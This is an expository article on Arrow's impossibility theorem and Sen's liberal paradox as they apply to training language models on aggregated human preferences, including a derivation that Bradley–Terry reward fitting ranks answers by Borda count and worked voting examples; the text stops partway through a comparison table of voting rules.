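# Which of Arrow's conditions a shared AI objective needs

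## Arrow's conditions and how training on many people's judgments fits them

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved his impossibility theorem around 1950, and it became the founding result of modern social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups can turn their members' preferences into collective decisions. The theorem concerns procedures that take everyone's ranking of some options and return one ranking for the whole group. Arrow listed a few seemingly modest conditions that such a procedure might be expected to meet, and showed that no procedure can meet them all when there are three or more options.

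Economists first applied Arrow's theorem to elections and welfare policy. It is now also used in artificial intelligence, because developers train language models on many people's judgments. They ask people which of a model's answers are better, combine the replies into a single score, and train the model to produce answers that score well. People disagree about answers, so whoever builds the score also decides, knowingly or not, whose view prevails in each case. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, therefore treat the loss function (the quantity that training reduces) as an implicit voting rule. On that reading, the theorem applies to the score, which must violate at least one of Arrow's conditions, and it remains an open question which one a developer can defend giving up.

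### What Arrow proved

Arrow's set-up has a fixed set of alternatives, meaning the things to rank, and a fixed, finite group of people. Each person ranks all the alternatives from best to worst, possibly with ties. Such a ranking is complete (of any two alternatives, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (someone who likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, likes x at least as much as z). A profile is one complete list of everybody's rankings. An aggregation rule takes a profile and returns a collective preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions on the rule in what has become their standard form:

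- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every logically possible profile.
- *Collective ordering*: the result is always complete and transitive, so it is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never runs in a circle.
- *Pareto condition*: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences become the collective ones in every profile.
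- *Arrow's independence* (in full, independence of irrelevant alternatives): if each person ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking of x against y is the same in both.

With at least three alternatives and at least two people, no aggregation rule meets all five conditions. With only two alternatives, a simple majority vote meets them all. Roughly, the conditions conflict because independence requires the rule to decide each pair of alternatives separately, and the results may not form a ranking unless one person decides every pair.

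Unrestricted domain requires the rule to give a result for every possible profile, meaning every combination of people's rankings. Three alternatives can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three people can produce 2,197 different profiles. Arrow imposed the condition because people choose a procedure before they know what preferences it will be applied to. A developer is in a similar position, because they fix a loss function before they collect any judgments.

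Arrow's independence condition holds the alternatives fixed and varies the preferences. If some people change their minds about z, but nobody changes their mind about x against y, the collective ranking of x against y must stay the same. Readers often take the condition to be about adding or removing an option. Arrow himself encouraged this reading with the example of a candidate who dies after the polls close, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, seems not to illustrate the condition.

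Arrow built two further commitments into his framework without listing them among his conditions, so they are easy to overlook. One is that the input is purely ordinal. A profile records which of two things a person prefers but not by how much, so a rule cannot distinguish someone who barely favours x from someone who would give up a great deal to get it. Arrow saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. He thought that even if strengths of preference were measurable, nothing determines how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference. Amartya Sen later made the ordinal restriction explicit. In his version, people supply numerical utilities, and any two sets of utilities that produce the same individual rankings must lead to the same collective ranking. A designer could plainly reject that requirement. The restriction also excludes grades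 such as "good" or "terrible", which carry more information than a ranking does without measuring intensity on a numerical scale. Arrow acknowledged this omission in a 2012 interview.

The other built-in commitment is the collective ordering. Arrow made it part of the definition of a "social welfare function", his name for an aggregation rule, which is why many summaries of the theorem mention only four conditions. Modern statements list it separately so that people can ask what becomes possible without it. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, point out that pairwise majority voting, which puts x above y whenever more people prefer x, meets every condition except the collective ordering.

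### A profile of 23 people

Majority voting can fail to produce an ordering, as a small example shows. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes 23 people who rank three alternatives. We can take these to be three answers, A, B and C, that a language model might give to the same prompt.

| | 4 people | 4 people | 9 people | 4 people | 2 people |
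|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | A | B | C | C |
| Middle | B | C | C | A | B |
| Worst | C | B | A | B | A |

In pairwise comparisons, A beats B by 12 to 11, because the first, second and fourth groups prefer it. B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, the widest margin of the three. These results form a majority cycle, so whichever answer the model gives, a majority of the 23 prefers a particular other one.

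Each of these people has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when their votes are added up. The Marquis de Condorcet described this phenomenon in 1785. Livson and Prokopenko present Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of it, in which any rule that meets the remaining conditions must produce a cycle for some set of individual rankings, as majority voting does here. A collective ranking of A, B and C has to overrule at least one of the three majorities, and well-known voting rules differ in which they overrule.

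### How the training works

The usual technique for training on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became the template, which OpenAI used to build its InstructGPT models.

Training begins with a language model that has learned only to continue text. People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step, counting those from both customers and labellers. The model learns to answer questions this way, but imitation is a poor way to convey what makes one acceptable answer better than another.

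The second step collects comparisons. The model produces several answers to the same prompt and a labeller ranks them. OpenAI showed its labellers between four and nine answers at a time, so that a single ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons, and did this for about 33,000 prompts. The developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. To connect numbers with choices they need an assumption about how people choose, and the customary one is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b depend only on the difference between their rewards:

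$$\Pr(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give two answers even odds of being chosen, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-reward answer about an 88% chance. Fitting means adjusting the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because without one it soon learns to give answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

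RLHF is now only one part of this stage of development. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside the imitation of written examples and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where answers can be checked. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply where a checker decides, because no one's rankings are used. It is relevant to the preference stage, which Lambert describes as being for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

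RLHF maps fairly directly onto Arrow's framework. The labellers are the voters, and the possible answers to a prompt are the alternatives. The developer knows the profile only through the labellers' comparisons. The fitting procedure is the aggregation rule, and the fitted reward is the collective ranking. RLHF automatically satisfies the collective ordering condition because the reward assigns each answer a number, and numbers can always be ranked. The fitted reward therefore cannot contain a cycle, even when the labellers' combined preferences do.

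### Where the fit is loose

Arrow assumed that everyone ranks every alternative, but in training a labeller sees only a handful of the practically endless possible answers to a prompt. Conitzer and colleagues point out that it is not even obvious what the alternatives are. They could be the few answers on the labeller's screen, every answer the model might give, probability distributions over answers (since a language model responds at random anyway), or in principle every possible setting of the network's parameters. The choice affects how Arrow's conditions apply. For example, a model that gives A to some users and B to others is a single alternative if alternatives are probability distributions, but it is not an alternative if they are the answers on the labeller's screen.

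The voters are also thinly represented. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that a small subset of evaluators supplies a sparse set of comparisons, from which the reward model has to generalise to new answers, new prompts and people who were not asked. An election has no counterpart to this. InstructGPT offers some evidence on generalising to new people. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on. The loss is small, but all the labellers came from one team of about 40 contractors, who were hired after a screening test and worked on data that was more than 96% English. The experiment is evidence about other contractors from the same pool,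 but very little evidence about a billion users. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to a specific group of people, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

A label also may not be a preference in Arrow's sense. OpenAI asked its labellers to infer what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, and gave them written instructions for judging. The labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A labeller who followed the instructions faithfully could therefore rank the same answers differently at each stage, so the ranking counted as the labeller's vote would partly reflect the choices of whoever wrote the instructions.

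The two fields differ most in how they understand disagreement. Standard RLHF, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, assumes that everyone's choices reflect one true reward function, apart from noise. If so, conflicting labels are measurement errors, the developer's task is to estimate that function, and Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but we can't tell from that figure how much of the remaining disagreement was carelessness and how much was a real difference of opinion. Disagreement about the capital of a country is surely noise, but disagreement about whether a model should help with a morally contested request is hard to explain that way. In such cases, the fitting procedure combines people's preferences, whatever its designers intended.

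### Why the fitted reward is a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. Each person gives an answer one point for every other answer they rank below it, and the rule ranks answers by their total points. This is equivalent to ranking answers by their average win rate against the other answers. The theorem relies on the idealised assumptions that every pair of answers comes up equally often, data are unlimited, and the reward model can assign any number to any answer.

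The proof is short. Write $p(a,b)$ for the share of people who prefer a to b, so that $p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1$. Under those idealisations, fitting the rewards means minimising

$$L(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} p(a,b)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big),$$

where the sum takes each pair in both orders. At the minimum, a small change in any one reward makes no difference to the loss. The derivative with respect to $r(a)$ works out as

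$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(a)} = \sum_{b \neq a} \Big[\sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) - p(a,b)\Big],$$

and setting it to zero gives

$$\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b) = \sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big).$$

The left side is the sum of $a$'s actual win rates, which is its Borda score up to a constant factor. The right side is the sum of the win rates that the fitted rewards imply. We can add one half to both sides, writing it on the right as $\sigma(0)$, the comparison of $a$ with itself. The right side then becomes $f(r(a))$, where $f(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - r(c))$ and the sum is over all answers. Since $f$ is the same for every answer and increases with $t$, one answer has a higher total win rate than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

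If everybody prefers one answer to all the others, its reward grows without limit and the training loss has no minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty on large rewards, and the ranking still follows the Borda count.

In the profile of 23 people, A gets 20 points (12 wins over B and 8 over C), B gets 24 and C gets 25. Solving the equations above gives rewards, centred on zero, of about −0.175 for A, 0.058 for B and 0.117 for C. The collective ranking is therefore C, then B, then A.

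| Comparison | Share of the 23 people | Share implied by the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 52.2% | 44.2% |
| B over C | 56.5% | 48.5% |
| C over A | 65.2% | 57.2% |

The rewards miss by the same eight percentage points on each pair, always in the direction of the cycle. The best fit only has to get each answer's total right across its pairs. A's surplus against B cancels its deficit against C, and the same happens for the other two answers, so the fit omits the circular part of people's preferences, and more data would not change this. The resulting rewards reverse two of the three majorities.

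Small differences like these can matter a good deal by the end of training. In the standard formulation that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model gives an answer with probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the model starts with equal chances of giving A, B and C, then with β at 1 it ends up giving C about 37% of the time, B 35% and A 28%. With β at 50, it gives C 95% of the time and almost never gives A. Without the penalty, the model gives only the Borda winner, as *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also shows. In this example the winner is C, which leads B by one point out of 69.

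The mathematics is older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to Ernst Zermelo and credit later authors with linking it to Borda's rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues' contribution was to apply it to feedback from people who differ in ways not recorded in the reward model's input. They also tested the result on synthetic data, placing alternatives on a line from 0 to 1. Each alternative was worth its own position, except that those from 0.8 upwards were worth either double their position or nothing, with equal probability. The average value therefore rises along the whole line, but the Borda score falls by about half at 0.8, because an alternative that is worthless half the time loses half its comparisons with nearly every other alternative. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda score.

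Real training departs from the idealisation in ways that change the rule. Answers that appear more often in the comparisons count for more in everyone's average, so the fitted reward measures success against whatever answers the developer happened to sample. Many developers also reduce several people's labels on a pair to the majority view before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule to Copeland's, which counts how many majority contests an answer wins and leaves A, B and C tied.

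The most problematic assumption is that the reward model can assign any number to any answer. A real reward model scores all answers with the same parameters, so it cannot raise one answer's score without changing others. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem about reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features of each answer. For a broad class of loss functions, including Bradley–Terry's, every person can prefer one answer to another while the fitted reward ranks the two in the opposite order. This violates the Pareto condition, which nobody in this debate proposes to give up. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but it does not show how common they are in large networks. Still, the Borda result is best read as describing how the method would behave without its other imperfections.

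Even in that best case, the method violates Arrow's independence condition. This follows from Arrow's theorem, because the method meets the other conditions. It produces a ranking for any profile. It respects unanimity, since an answer that everyone prefers to another also does at least as well against each of the rest. It pools the data without recording who gave which label, so it satisfies anonymity (swapping two people's judgments changes nothing) and therefore non-dictatorship.

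In the profile of 23, independence is violated if two of the four people who rank the answers C, A, B switch to A, C, B. Nobody has changed their opinion of B, which still beats C by 13 to 10 and still has 24 points. But C has lost two comparisons with A and falls from 25 points to 23. B is now on top, and a model trained hard on the new judgments would switch from giving C to giving B. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph on game theory and reinforcement learning, says that in standard practice, how the fitted reward ranks two answers depends on the other comparisons in the dataset. Developers who train in the ordinary way have therefore already given up Arrow's independence, even if they never considered it.

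## The case that every condition binds and no shared objective can be fair

Some writers conclude from Arrow's theorem that no developer can train one system fairly for everyone. They regard each of the five conditions as a minimum requirement for any democratic procedure. Because a shared objective has to break at least one, they argue, it will wrong somebody whatever the developer does.

Each condition has a reason behind it. A rule with a restricted domain has no answer for some combinations of opinions, and the people who hold those opinions could fairly complain. The collective ordering protects people from whoever sets the agenda. Suppose the 23 people in the earlier example vote on two answers first and then put the winner against the third. C wins if they start with A against B, A wins if they start with B against C, and B wins if they start with A against C. Arrow later defended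 the ordering by arguing that a collective choice should not depend on the path taken to it. Non-dictatorship hardly needs a defence, and Arrow thought nobody could dispute the Pareto condition except on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want".

Independence is harder to motivate, and the best argument for it concerns manipulation. Borda count, which violates it, puts C one point ahead of B among the 23 people. Nine of them rank the answers B, C, A. If two of the nine falsely rank A, their last choice, above C, then C loses two points and their favourite, B, wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the political scientist Iain McLean, who argues for this reason that voting methods ought to satisfy independence.

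Each condition looks modest on its own, but together they conflict. William Riker, another political scientist, argued in 1982 that this conflict makes government by the will of the people an incoherent idea. The argument about AI is the same, with "human values" in place of "the will of the people".

### How the proof works

The proof shows that the other conditions together concentrate all power in one person. This version follows UC San Diego's lecture notes *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem* (2011), which are based on Amartya Sen's treatment. A group of people is *decisive* for A over B if the collective ranking puts A above B whenever everyone in the group prefers A to B, whatever anyone else thinks. The Pareto condition guarantees that at least one group, the whole population, is decisive for every pair.

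The first step shows that a group decisive for one pair is decisive for all pairs. Suppose that group G is decisive for A over B. Consider a profile in which everyone in G ranks the alternatives A, B, C, while everyone else puts B first and ranks A and C below it in whichever order they like. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to handle this profile, and the other conditions fix the result:

- A goes above B, because G is decisive for that pair.
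- B goes above C, by the Pareto condition, because everyone prefers B to C.
- A therefore goes above C, by the collective ordering.

This holds however the people outside G rank A and C. By independence, the shared ranking of A and C depends only on how people rank those two, so the result holds in every profile where G's members prefer A to C, which makes G decisive for A over C as well. Similar profiles establish that G is decisive for the remaining pairs.

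The second step shows that a decisive group of two or more people always contains a smaller decisive group. Split G into two parts and take this profile:

| | First part of G | Second part of G | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

All of G prefers B to C, so the rule ranks B above C. It must also rank A against C. If it ranks A above C, the first part of G has prevailed over everyone else, because only its members prefer A to C. If it ranks C above A or level with it, then B ranks above A, and only the second part of G prefers B to A. Either way, one part of G has prevailed over everyone else on some pair, and by independence it will prevail on that pair whenever each person ranks those two options as they do here.

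This is slightly weaker than decisiveness, which has to hold whatever the others think. But it is enough to repeat the first step, because there too everyone outside G ranked B above A. The smaller group is therefore decisive for every pair. We can keep splitting the decisive group, and since the population is finite, we end with one person who is decisive for every pair. Arrow called such a person a dictator.

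The proof relies heavily on independence, because without it each result would hold only for the preference profile constructed to produce it. The ordering condition matters more in the second step than in the first. Piggins (2017) notes in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems* that the first step needs only strict preference to be transitive, while the second needs transitivity for ties too.

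### From extrapolated volition to RLHF

Writers on AI safety worried about Arrow's theorem before anyone trained language models on human comparisons. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the forum user lukeprog (2011) asked what such an AI should do if those improved preferences still conflicted, and gave four criteria for combining them.

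Three of the four conditions are versions of non-dictatorship, the Pareto condition and independence, which is often stated, as here, in terms of adding an option. The fourth, "determinism", requires the AI to make the same decision whenever the choices and its utility function are the same. This is much weaker than requiring a collective ordering, since majority voting can return the same cycle every time. The contradiction arises only because lukeprog also assumes that the AI has a single utility function, which ranks every outcome.

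lukeprog in fact thought the proposal could survive, because neuroscience suggested that brains encode how strongly people prefer things, and Arrow's theorem covers only rankings. A follow-up post, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), replied that a 1977 theorem by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler extends the impossibility to strengths of preference. Its anonymous author considered Arrow's theorem potentially one of the strongest objections to Yudkowsky's idea, but also thought that weakening independence might be feasible. So even this early statement of the objection left a way out. Later, *On Controllability of AI* (2020) took up Peter Eckersley's argument, which sets Arrow's theorem beside similar results in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that differ in who exists.

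Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied the argument to RLHF. Mishra sets aside the common complaint that RLHF labellers are unrepresentative and asks whether a perfectly representative group could train a model democratically. The paper lists Pareto, independence, transitivity and no dictator as axioms. It also implicitly assumes unrestricted domain, since labellers may hold any ranking.

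Mishra infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while treating every labeller equally. Mishra then uses a second theorem, Sen's liberal paradox, to make the stronger claim that RLHF cannot produce a universally aligned model, because it cannot respect the private preferences of more than one person. Mishra advises developers to publish their voting rule in the model card (the factual document released with a model) or agree on a common rule, and to build models for narrow groups of users.

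The strong claim has, if anything, become more sweeping since then. According to *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026), Arrow's theorem rules out any definition of society's best interest that is fair, consistent and non-dictatorial, although overall welfare can still rise over time. *Institutional AI* (2026) similarly argues that no single reward function can align with every group when preferences conflict. Written principles don't solve the problem either, because developers must still turn them into a single score before training on them.

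That last argument is correct, but it doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem. If 60 people want a model to answer a question and 40 want it to refuse, a policy of always answering or always refusing will disappoint some of them. Yet with only those two options, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions. Mishra distinguishes Arrow's result from the obvious fact that democratic decisions leave minorities unhappy.

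*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) cites a version of Arrow's theorem with only three conditions: independence, non-dictatorship and non-imposition, which roughly means that people's preferences can affect how any two options rank. As stated, these three do not conflict, because a rule that always reverses one particular person's ranking meets all of them. Arrow's list excludes that rule through the Pareto condition. The paper's own, more useful result is that no reward model can reproduce the majority's preference on every pair of answers exactly when those preferences contain a cycle. Whether such a reward model exists therefore depends on what people actually prefer. A developer only needs to look for cycles of three answers, since any longer cycle also contains one.

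### Checking Mishra's examples

Mishra illustrates each theorem with a small example, and both contain mistakes. The first is meant to show that reasonable voting rules can disagree. Three groups of labellers rank three options:

| | 30% | 45% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Middle | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Worst | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Mishra writes that plurality voting selects option 1 and a "simple majority" rule selects option 2. But plurality voting counts only first choices, so it selects option 2, with 45%. Pairwise majority voting selects no winner because the majorities form a cycle: 55% prefer 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1. Option 1 wins an instant runoff, which eliminates option 3 and transfers its 25% to option 1. Mishra mentions a ranked choice when describing the majority rule, so the most likely explanation is that the two results are swapped.

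Swapping them back makes the point hold again, and the profile of 23 people supports it more strongly. Plurality selects B there, with nine first choices. An instant runoff eliminates C and then selects A by 12 votes to 11. Borda count selects C. Three familiar rules that all treat people equally therefore pick three different winners from the same 23 rankings.

The second example concerns rights. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began with the idea that some choices are a person's own business, such as the colour of their walls. His condition of minimal liberalism requires only that at least two people each have one pair of alternatives on which their own preference decides. He proved that no rule can guarantee this for every profile and also satisfy the Pareto condition. The theorem requires only that the rule always choose something, so it holds without assuming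 independence or a full collective ranking.

Sen's illustration has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude can read it (option 1), Lewd can read it (option 2), or nobody can (option 3). Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it (3, 1, 2). Lewd would like to read it, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more (1, 2, 3). Each person should decide whether to read the book themselves, so 3 must rank above 1, as Prude prefers, and 2 above 3, as Lewd prefers. But both prefer 1 to 2, so 1 must also rank above 2. These three requirements form a cycle, which rules out every option because each ranks below another.

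In Mishra's adaptation, the options are three statements a model might make about a political party: it is fascist (1), it is not fascist (2), or its agenda is too complicated for either label (3). Labeller A ranks them 3, 1, 2, as Prude does, but labeller B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra protects the same two pairs as Sen and reports an inconsistency. The table compares the two cases.

| | Sen: 3-1-2 and 1-2-3 | Mishra: 3-1-2 and 2-3-1 |
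|---|---|---|
| Protected choice between 1 and 3 | 3 above 1 | 3 above 1 |
| Protected choice between 2 and 3 | 2 above 3 | 2 above 3 |
| What both people prefer | 1 above 2 | 3 above 1 |
| Result | a cycle | 2, then 3, then 1 |

Mishra's rankings produce no paradox. If the model gives statement 2, it respects both protected choices, and there is no other statement that both labellers prefer. A paradox would appear if labeller A had the right to decide between statements 1 and 2 and labeller B between statements 2 and 3, but it is hard to see why the question of whether a party is fascist should be private to labeller A.

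The larger problem with applying Sen's theorem to RLHF is that when every user gets the same answer, hardly any choice between two answers is one person's own business. The theorem fits better if an alternative specifies what each user gets. If an assistant can use crude language with one of two users, or with neither, and these users feel about crude language as Prude and Lewd feel about the book, Sen's conflict returns in full. The conflict depends on people caring about what the assistant says to someone else, as Julian Blau showed for the general case in 1975. Giving each user a separate model would not remove it, since each could control their own model and both could still prefer a different overall outcome.

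### What the theorems don't settle

Even if we correct the examples and accept both theorems, Mishra's conclusions go further than the theorems. Treating every labeller equally is anonymity, which isn't one of Arrow's conditions. Many rules satisfy it, including the three that gave different results for the 23 people. By Arrow's theorem, none of these rules meets all of his conditions, but it doesn't follow that they are equally good or that a developer has no reason to prefer one.

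Suppose one developer trains on Borda scores, and another copies a single contractor's ranking and ignores everyone else. Each rule breaks exactly one of Arrow's conditions, but nobody believes the two rules are equally bad. So the claim that every condition binds can't mean that every violation is equally serious, and without that assumption the theorem gives no reason to stop comparing rules.

Research on reward models mostly makes such comparisons. Halpern and colleagues use conditions of this kind to identify which alignment methods fail in which ways. The Pareto condition has proved demanding. Linear reward models can fail it, as *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) also discusses, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) extends this result to more flexible reward models, whose scores are polynomials of bounded degree in an answer's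 features. A developer could respond to these failures by changing the method, but no method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions at once. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) belongs to a line of work that treats violations as a matter of degree.

Mishra's claim about universal alignment, that any model built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, does not follow from Sen's theorem. Sen proved that for any rule there is some profile at which the rule overrides either a protected choice or a unanimous preference. He did not prove that the profile a developer actually faces is one of these, still less that the rule overrides every user. Every user may well disagree with a widely used model about something, but that is a prediction about people's opinions and needs separate evidence.

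A more modest goal may also be available. As the student essayist aashishreddy reports in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit accept Arrow's theorem but deny that it means giving up on aligning AI with society. They propose that systems follow priorities on which people broadly agree, such as avoiding loss of life, and fall back on fundamental rights where society is divided. As aashishreddy points out, the fallback is open to Sen's objection because rights can conflict with unanimous preferences. Following only the agreed priorities avoids that objection but leaves the system without guidance on the questions that divide people.

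Arrow called his conditions value judgments and accepted that a procedure sometimes should not satisfy them all. A developer's choice of which condition to relax is therefore also a value judgment, and it cannot be derived from the data. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows one way to make this judgment openly. The developer first states what the system must not do to people, for instance by limiting the harm to any individual or group, and then derives the training procedure that gives the highest total welfare within those limits. The method requires measuring people's utilities and assumes that they depend linearly on a fixed set of features, but it lets others see and dispute the developer's judgment.

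Mishra's proposal for disclosure holds up for the same reason, and it doesn't depend on either of the faulty examples. Two companies could hire labellers with identical preferences and still train models that behave differently, because they combined the labels differently. An auditor who saw only the labels could not predict how either model would behave. Mishra noted in 2023 that developers such as OpenAI did not report their voting rules. Few developers would say they have a voting rule, so a useful disclosure would have to describe the steps that amount to one: which answers the labellers compared and how often, whether the developer reduced several labels to a majority verdict before fitting, and which loss function it used.

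## The case for dropping independence and keeping rankings

Social choice theorists have mostly responded to Arrow's theorem by weakening independence. They keep rankings as the input and a single ranking as the output, and accept that the group's order of A and B may depend on where people place C. Conitzer and colleagues see this as the main lesson of the work since Arrow. A rule that uses only rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies (small groups that get their way whenever they agree) and vetoers (people who can each block a collective preference). Standard RLHF already violates independence, because Bradley–Terry fitting amounts to a Borda count. The open questions are whether a developer can defend this violation and what weaker condition to require instead.

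### Three conditions with one name

At least three conditions go by the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and RLHF fares differently on each.

Arrow's independence condition covers changes in people's rankings while the set of answers stays fixed. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) distinguishes it from a version named after John Nash, which covers changes in the set of answers. For rankings, the corresponding requirement is that deleting one answer doesn't change the order of the others. Borda count violates this too. In the profile of 23 people, B leads A by 24 points to 20, but if the developer deletes C, A beats B by 12 to 11.

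A procedure can meet one of these conditions and violate the other. Suppose a developer fits a reward model once and then bans one of the answers. The remaining answers keep their scores, so their order doesn't change. But that order depends on how people ranked the banned answer when the developer fitted the model, which violates Arrow's condition.

The third condition, from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, concerns a single person who chooses with some randomness. It requires the odds of picking a over b to be the same whatever else is on offer. The Bradley–Terry model, when extended to larger menus, meets it because the chance of picking an answer is proportional to $e^{r}$, so the odds of a against b are always $e^{r(a)-r(b)}$.

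The 23 people, taken together, violate Luce's condition. Offered only A and B, they favour A by 12 to 11, but when each names a favourite among all three options, eight name A and nine name B. Standard RLHF assumes Luce's condition, which a divided population can easily violate, and the reward it fits violates Arrow's. The Bradley–Terry model "satisfies IIA" only in Luce's sense.

### What Arrow's independence protects

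Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, gives two practical reasons for wanting independence. One is that it lets people decide among a few options without considering every possible option. This matters a great deal for language models, since nobody can rank all the possible answers to a prompt. If a rule satisfies independence, labels on two answers are enough to order them. Otherwise, the order can depend on which other answers the labellers saw.

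The other reason is protection against manipulation, which can involve adding options as well as misreporting rankings. In Young's example, 100 people consider three serious options. Majorities prefer a to b by 51 to 49, a to c by 54 to 46, and b to c by 68 to 32. Borda count ranks them b, a, c. A strategist then adds three options that each lose to a, b and c by majority vote. Borda count now ranks the serious options c, a, b, the exact reverse, although nobody has changed their mind about them.

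Independence also keeps a rule from guessing how strongly people feel from where they place other options. Condorcet objected to Borda count on this ground in the 1780s, with an example of 81 voters and three candidates:

| | 30 | 1 | 29 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Peter | Peter | Paul | Paul | Jack | Jack |
| Middle | Paul | Jack | Peter | Jack | Peter | Paul |
| Worst | Jack | Paul | Jack | Peter | Paul | Peter |

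Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, which makes him the Condorcet winner, the candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others. But Borda count puts Paul first, with 109 points to Peter's 101. Condorcet complained that Borda count mixes comparisons with Jack into the judgment between Peter and Paul. Any other scheme that gives more points for first place than for second also puts Paul ahead of Peter, because Paul has 39 first places and 31 second places, while Peter has 31 and 39.

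### The information in a third option

The economist Eric Maskin thinks that Condorcet and Arrow discarded something useful. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), he accepts one purpose of independence, which is to stop spoilers, options that take first-place votes from a similar option and so let a third win. But he argues that Arrow's condition is stronger than this purpose requires.

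Suppose that 45 of 100 people rank three options x, z, y and the other 55 rank them y, x, z. Borda count gives x 145 points and y 110. If the 45 then move z to the bottom, x still has 145 points, but y rises to 155 and overtakes it. Arrow's independence condition forbids this because nobody has changed how they rank x against y. Maskin replies that z cannot have split the vote, since it was never anybody's first choice, and that its position is evidence about the 45, who probably saw a larger difference between x and y when they placed z between them.

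His argument for "probably" supposes that an observer knows a person attaches three different values to the three options, but has no idea in advance which value goes with which option. The gap between x and y is the highest value minus the lowest if the person ranks x, z, y, but only the highest minus the middle if the person ranks x, y, z. So the expected gap is larger when z lies between x and y, whatever the values are.

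The assumption that the options look alike beforehand suits RLHF fairly well, since a developer usually samples the answers to a prompt from one model and chooses the loss function before seeing them. But a larger gap in rank indicates a stronger preference only on average, and someone may rank x, z, y while barely caring about any of them. Borda count also goes further than the argument supports, because it lets one person's two-place preference for x over y exactly cancel two other people's one-place preferences for y over x. Maskin acknowledges that this compares preferences between people, and says that the comparison follows from his conditions jointly, since none of them involves such comparisons on its own.

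### Three rules on the same 23 rankings

Once a developer gives up Arrow's independence condition, many voting rules become available. As noted earlier, Borda count and instant runoff pick different winners from the 23 rankings. Conitzer and colleagues compare both rules with a third, ranked pairs.

Ranked pairs accepts majority results in order of size, largest first, and skips any that would complete a cycle. Here it accepts C over A (15 to 8) and then B over C (13 to 10). It skips A over B (12 to 11) because that would complete a cycle.

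| Rule | Ranking | Majorities it overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C, B, A | A over B (12–11) and B over C (13–10) |
| Instant runoff | A, B, C | C over A (15–8) |
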